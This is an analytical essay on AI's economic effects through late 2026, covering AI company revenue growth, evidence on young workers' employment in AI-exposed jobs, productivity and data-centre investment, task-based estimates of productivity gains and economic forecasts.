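Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 16% a month from July to December 2025, then by more than 40% a month until May 2026. Around the time growth sped up, programmers began to trust coding agents. Wiblin dates this change to December 2025, when many people who used Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code said that agents had become really good. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the analyst Patience (2026) attributes the rise in revenue mainly to Claude Code and adoption by businesses.

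Two details in Anthropic's accounts support this explanation. If its retention figure covers all customers, roughly 70% of its revenue comes from customers it already had a year earlier, so most of the growth can't be due to new ones. The share of sales made through cloud marketplaces hardly changed, from 47% in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, so the jump did not come from a new sales channel. Existing customers apparently found much more for the product to do. But this is only one company, and increases in its computing capacity or the spread of AI budgets among large firms could have contributed.

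It is less clear that removing a hobble caused the jump. Anthropic had already been selling Claude Code for months, and METR found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code. The new model therefore probably mattered more than the scaffold. Some of its improvement may have come from post-training and some from a better base model. Only the post-training gains would count as unhobbling, and Anthropic has not published enough about the model to separate the two.

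Reasoning is a clearer case of unhobbling, but it had no such visible effect on sales. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. When Epoch AI looked for a change in OpenAI's revenue growth up to August 2025, the best fit was a change at the end of 2023. Its method allowed for only one change, so it could have missed a smaller one later. A weak effect would make sense, however, because most paying customers were still using products without reasoning. Before GPT-5, only about 7% of Plus subscribers used a thinking model on a given day, according to figures OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in August 2025.

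OpenAI's sales in autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September, when OpenAI also cut prices. They did not rise after GPT-6.2, which scored higher on benchmarks than its predecessor but did no better on Epoch AI's real work. Sales had already stalled in October, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, so the model can't explain why the stall began, though Hindustan Times' sources largely blame it for the flat revenue. OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most users for GPT-6.2 at launch, and two weeks of sales at the wrong price are weak evidence of demand.

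## Are jobs, wages and productivity changing yet?

By late 2026, AI's effects were easier to see in the hiring of young Americans than in total employment, pay or national productivity. Employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the American jobs most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but most of the improvement began before generative AI was widely used. Building data centres has added slightly to GDP, but that gain doesn't show whether AI makes anyone more productive.

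### Total employment and pay

The American job market as a whole shows little sign of disruption. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0%, half a point lower than a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026).

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of jobs Americans do, because stable total employment could hide people being pushed out of some occupations and into others. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that this mix was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI did not fall, and unemployed people from those occupations did not take longer to find work, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. But that period ended in August 2025, before the arrival of the coding agents that programmers began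 to trust that winter.

Employers rarely blame AI for layoffs. Clubic reports that they cited it for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or 4.5%. That share may be too high, because some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but it also leaves out jobs that disappear when firms stop filling vacancies.

The most precise evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys about chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. If chatbot users' pay rose by 4% and similar workers' pay by 3%, the estimated effect of chatbots would be 1 percentage point, assuming the two groups' pay would otherwise have moved together. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out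 one larger than 2% after two years.

Most Danish employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and workers who used them reported benefits. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* describes new duties, such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. Some users also moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

A real effect could still fall below the 2% limit. If Danes used AI for 4.5% of their hours, as Americans did around the end of 2025, and it saved them a quarter of that time, they would gain only about 1%. The study rules out a rapid transformation by chatbots but provides little evidence about agents.

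*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people used Claude most. It found no effect on employment. Wage growth fell most among the lowest earners and did not change significantly among top earners, which is a strange pattern for a technology used mostly by office workers. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may have been a return to normal.

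### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, in data that now run to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

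From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay hardly differed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them think or learn.

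These results are compatible with Yale's. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups at the start, so those young workers were at most 5.7% of the sample. A shortfall of 21 percentage points among them is about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to notice in national totals.

Young workers in France may be facing something similar. Clubic reports that employment of people aged 15 to 29 in the computing industry fell by 7.4% in the year to the end of 2025, while the industry's output kept growing. But this is only one industry, and it had other reasons to stop hiring.

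### Did AI cause the fall?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study in which job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but the decline started in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year.

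Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. They tested interest rates and other explanations by comparing more and less exposed occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

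| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

The result for interest rates is less decisive than it looks because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020. Those changes mainly affected industries that make goods, so the measure may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. A better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

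**Over-hiring.** Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cuts seem to explain little of the gap. It barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. However, exposed jobs in general also boomed in 2020, rising 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs before falling 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022, but the other 17 need a different explanation.

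**Education.** Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

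A high exposure score means that AI could help with a job's tasks, not that anyone uses it for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and got similar results with all of them. The choice of employment data matters more. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data for the same years. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations.

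AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, since none of the other explanations predicts a fall concentrated where AI does the task itself. But for the country as a whole, 19% looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate. The timing also suggests that AI isn't the only cause, because the gap began to open in 2023, when models could do very little of a junior employee's job without help. Some employers may have hired less because they expected better models, though.

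*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, takes a similar view. It finds some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and describes the overall effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed.

### American productivity

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) puts the increase over the whole year at 2.1%. Both numbers will probably be revised up, because three weeks after the bureau published them, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth in the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%,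 according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. ChatGPT did not exist for the first three years of this faster growth, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that came before generative AI spread. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the latest year, no faster than the average since 2019, so useful agents have not yet visibly sped up growth.

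Some of the growth may not reflect better technology. When demand is strong, a firm can raise output per hour by keeping the same staff and machines busier. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) with this effect removed. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that productivity by that measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Such estimates are uncertain from one year to the next, and they could miss some real gains because businesses' spending on reorganisation goes uncounted (the productivity J-curve).

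The Tribune reports that workers' share of output also fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect this if AI were replacing labour, but the share can fall for many other reasons, such as higher profits in industries that hardly use AI.

### The effect of building data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He found that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, and imports add nothing to American GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP (1.3% × 0.25).

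Rising technology share prices had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the buildings and the higher share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Furman's estimate leaves out productivity. He believes AI has begun to raise it a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Extra demand lasts only as long as the spending, but productivity gains can outlast the construction, since a firm that has learned to do its accounts in half the time keeps that benefit. If the building boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

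Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). Two such years would raise GDP by about 0.6%, twice Furman's figure for construction and equipment alone. The firm expects investment to slow eventually because it thinks AI companies are very unlikely to reach the roughly $2 trillion in revenue they would need by the early 2030s to justify the current pace.

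### From tasks to the whole economy

To estimate how much AI could raise national productivity, economists often use a simple multiplication:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

The share is measured by cost. If tasks that account for 5% of the economy's costs become 20% cheaper, the same output costs 1% less (0.05 × 0.20).

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics later the same year, applied this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed that using it would be worth the cost in 23% of these within ten years. That left 4.6% of tasks. From two experiments with early language models, he took an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half of all costs, so the total saving on each affected task was about 14.4%.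 The gain was therefore

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 23% was the weakest of these inputs because it came from a study of computer vision, such as checking products with a camera. Acemoglu's resulting estimate was 4.6% of tasks after a decade, but Americans were already using AI for about 4.5% of their working hours by the end of 2025. At a saving of 14.4%, that would imply a gain of about 0.65%, though an hour spent with AI is not the same as a task made cheaper. Finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported changes in revenue and employment that implied a similar gain of 0.6% for 2025, but the match may be a coincidence.

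The saving may have grown too. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studied firms' spending and found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about 3 cents of AI. If firms could do this for every affected task, they would save 97% of its labour cost, or about 52% of its total cost. This is far too optimistic as an average, because firms replace labour first where AI is cheapest, and an AI bill doesn't include the hours people spend checking the work.

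The table shows how the answer changes with each input. The middle rows replace Acemoglu's 23% with 41%, the share of freelance projects that the best model completed in the Remote Labor Index in November 2026.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Saving per task | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu in 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 41% of exposed tasks, old saving | 8.2% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| 41% of exposed tasks, 3-cent saving | 8.2% | 52% | 4.3% |
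| All exposed tasks, old saving | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All exposed tasks, 3-cent saving | 20% | 52% | 10% |

The last figure is about 15 times the first, although the method is the same. Freelance design projects are a poor sample of exposed tasks, so the middle rows are rough estimates. Still, models have improved so much since 2024 that 0.7% now looks too low as an estimate of the eventual gain. Even the last row could be too low, since the 20% figure predates agents and the formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

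The formula also can't show how long the gain will take. A 10% gain adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth if it takes ten years, and about a third of a point if it takes thirty.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect AI to improve rapidly and the economy to respond modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a strong forecasting record and 401 members of the public. The median person in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

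The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Economists gave it a 14% chance. If it happened, the experts expected growth of around 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs.

The 14% may already be out of date, because the survey closed before most of 2026's progress and forecasters had also underestimated AI the year before. But a higher chance of rapid progress would not settle the experts' disagreement, which was mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy and much less about whether it would arrive.

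Much of that disagreement could come from different assumptions about how long organisations will take to use AI well. Suppose AI eventually raises productivity by 10%, and the gain spreads along an S-shaped curve. If going from 10% to 90% of that gain takes 8 years, AI adds about 1.1 points a year to growth in the first five years after the 10% mark. If it takes 30 years, AI adds about 0.2 points a year over the same period. The survey's 2.5% is half a point above the usual medium-run forecast, a gap that falls between these two figures. Two economists could therefore agree about what AI can do and how much it will eventually raise productivity, and still give very different forecasts for 2031.

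### What should change first?

If the delay is short, hiring of juniors should fall early, because a firm can leave a job unfilled without paying severance or redesigning a department. Prices of digital services, such as translation and simple web design, should fall soon afterwards, because a freelancer who finishes a day's work in an hour can undercut the others, and customers can switch easily. Layoffs and faster national productivity growth would follow.

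The ADP data fit the first step, but prices so far do not clearly fit the second. Carollo and colleagues found that software prices had risen, perhaps partly because companies were charging for added AI features. But a software subscription differs from a translation, so this is only weak evidence against a short delay.

If the delay is long, we should at first see employees taking on new tasks and firms spending more on AI, training and software, while pay, hours and measured productivity stay flat or even dip. Humlum and Vestergaard found much of this in Denmark. Junior hiring could still fall in a few occupations, such as programming, where AI is useful without much reorganisation.

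Employment might change suddenly. Firms often put off painful reorganisations until a recession. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*, Furman fears that in the next recession companies will lay people off and never rehire them because AI can do the work. Several years of postponed job losses could then happen within a few months, even if AI had improved no faster than before.
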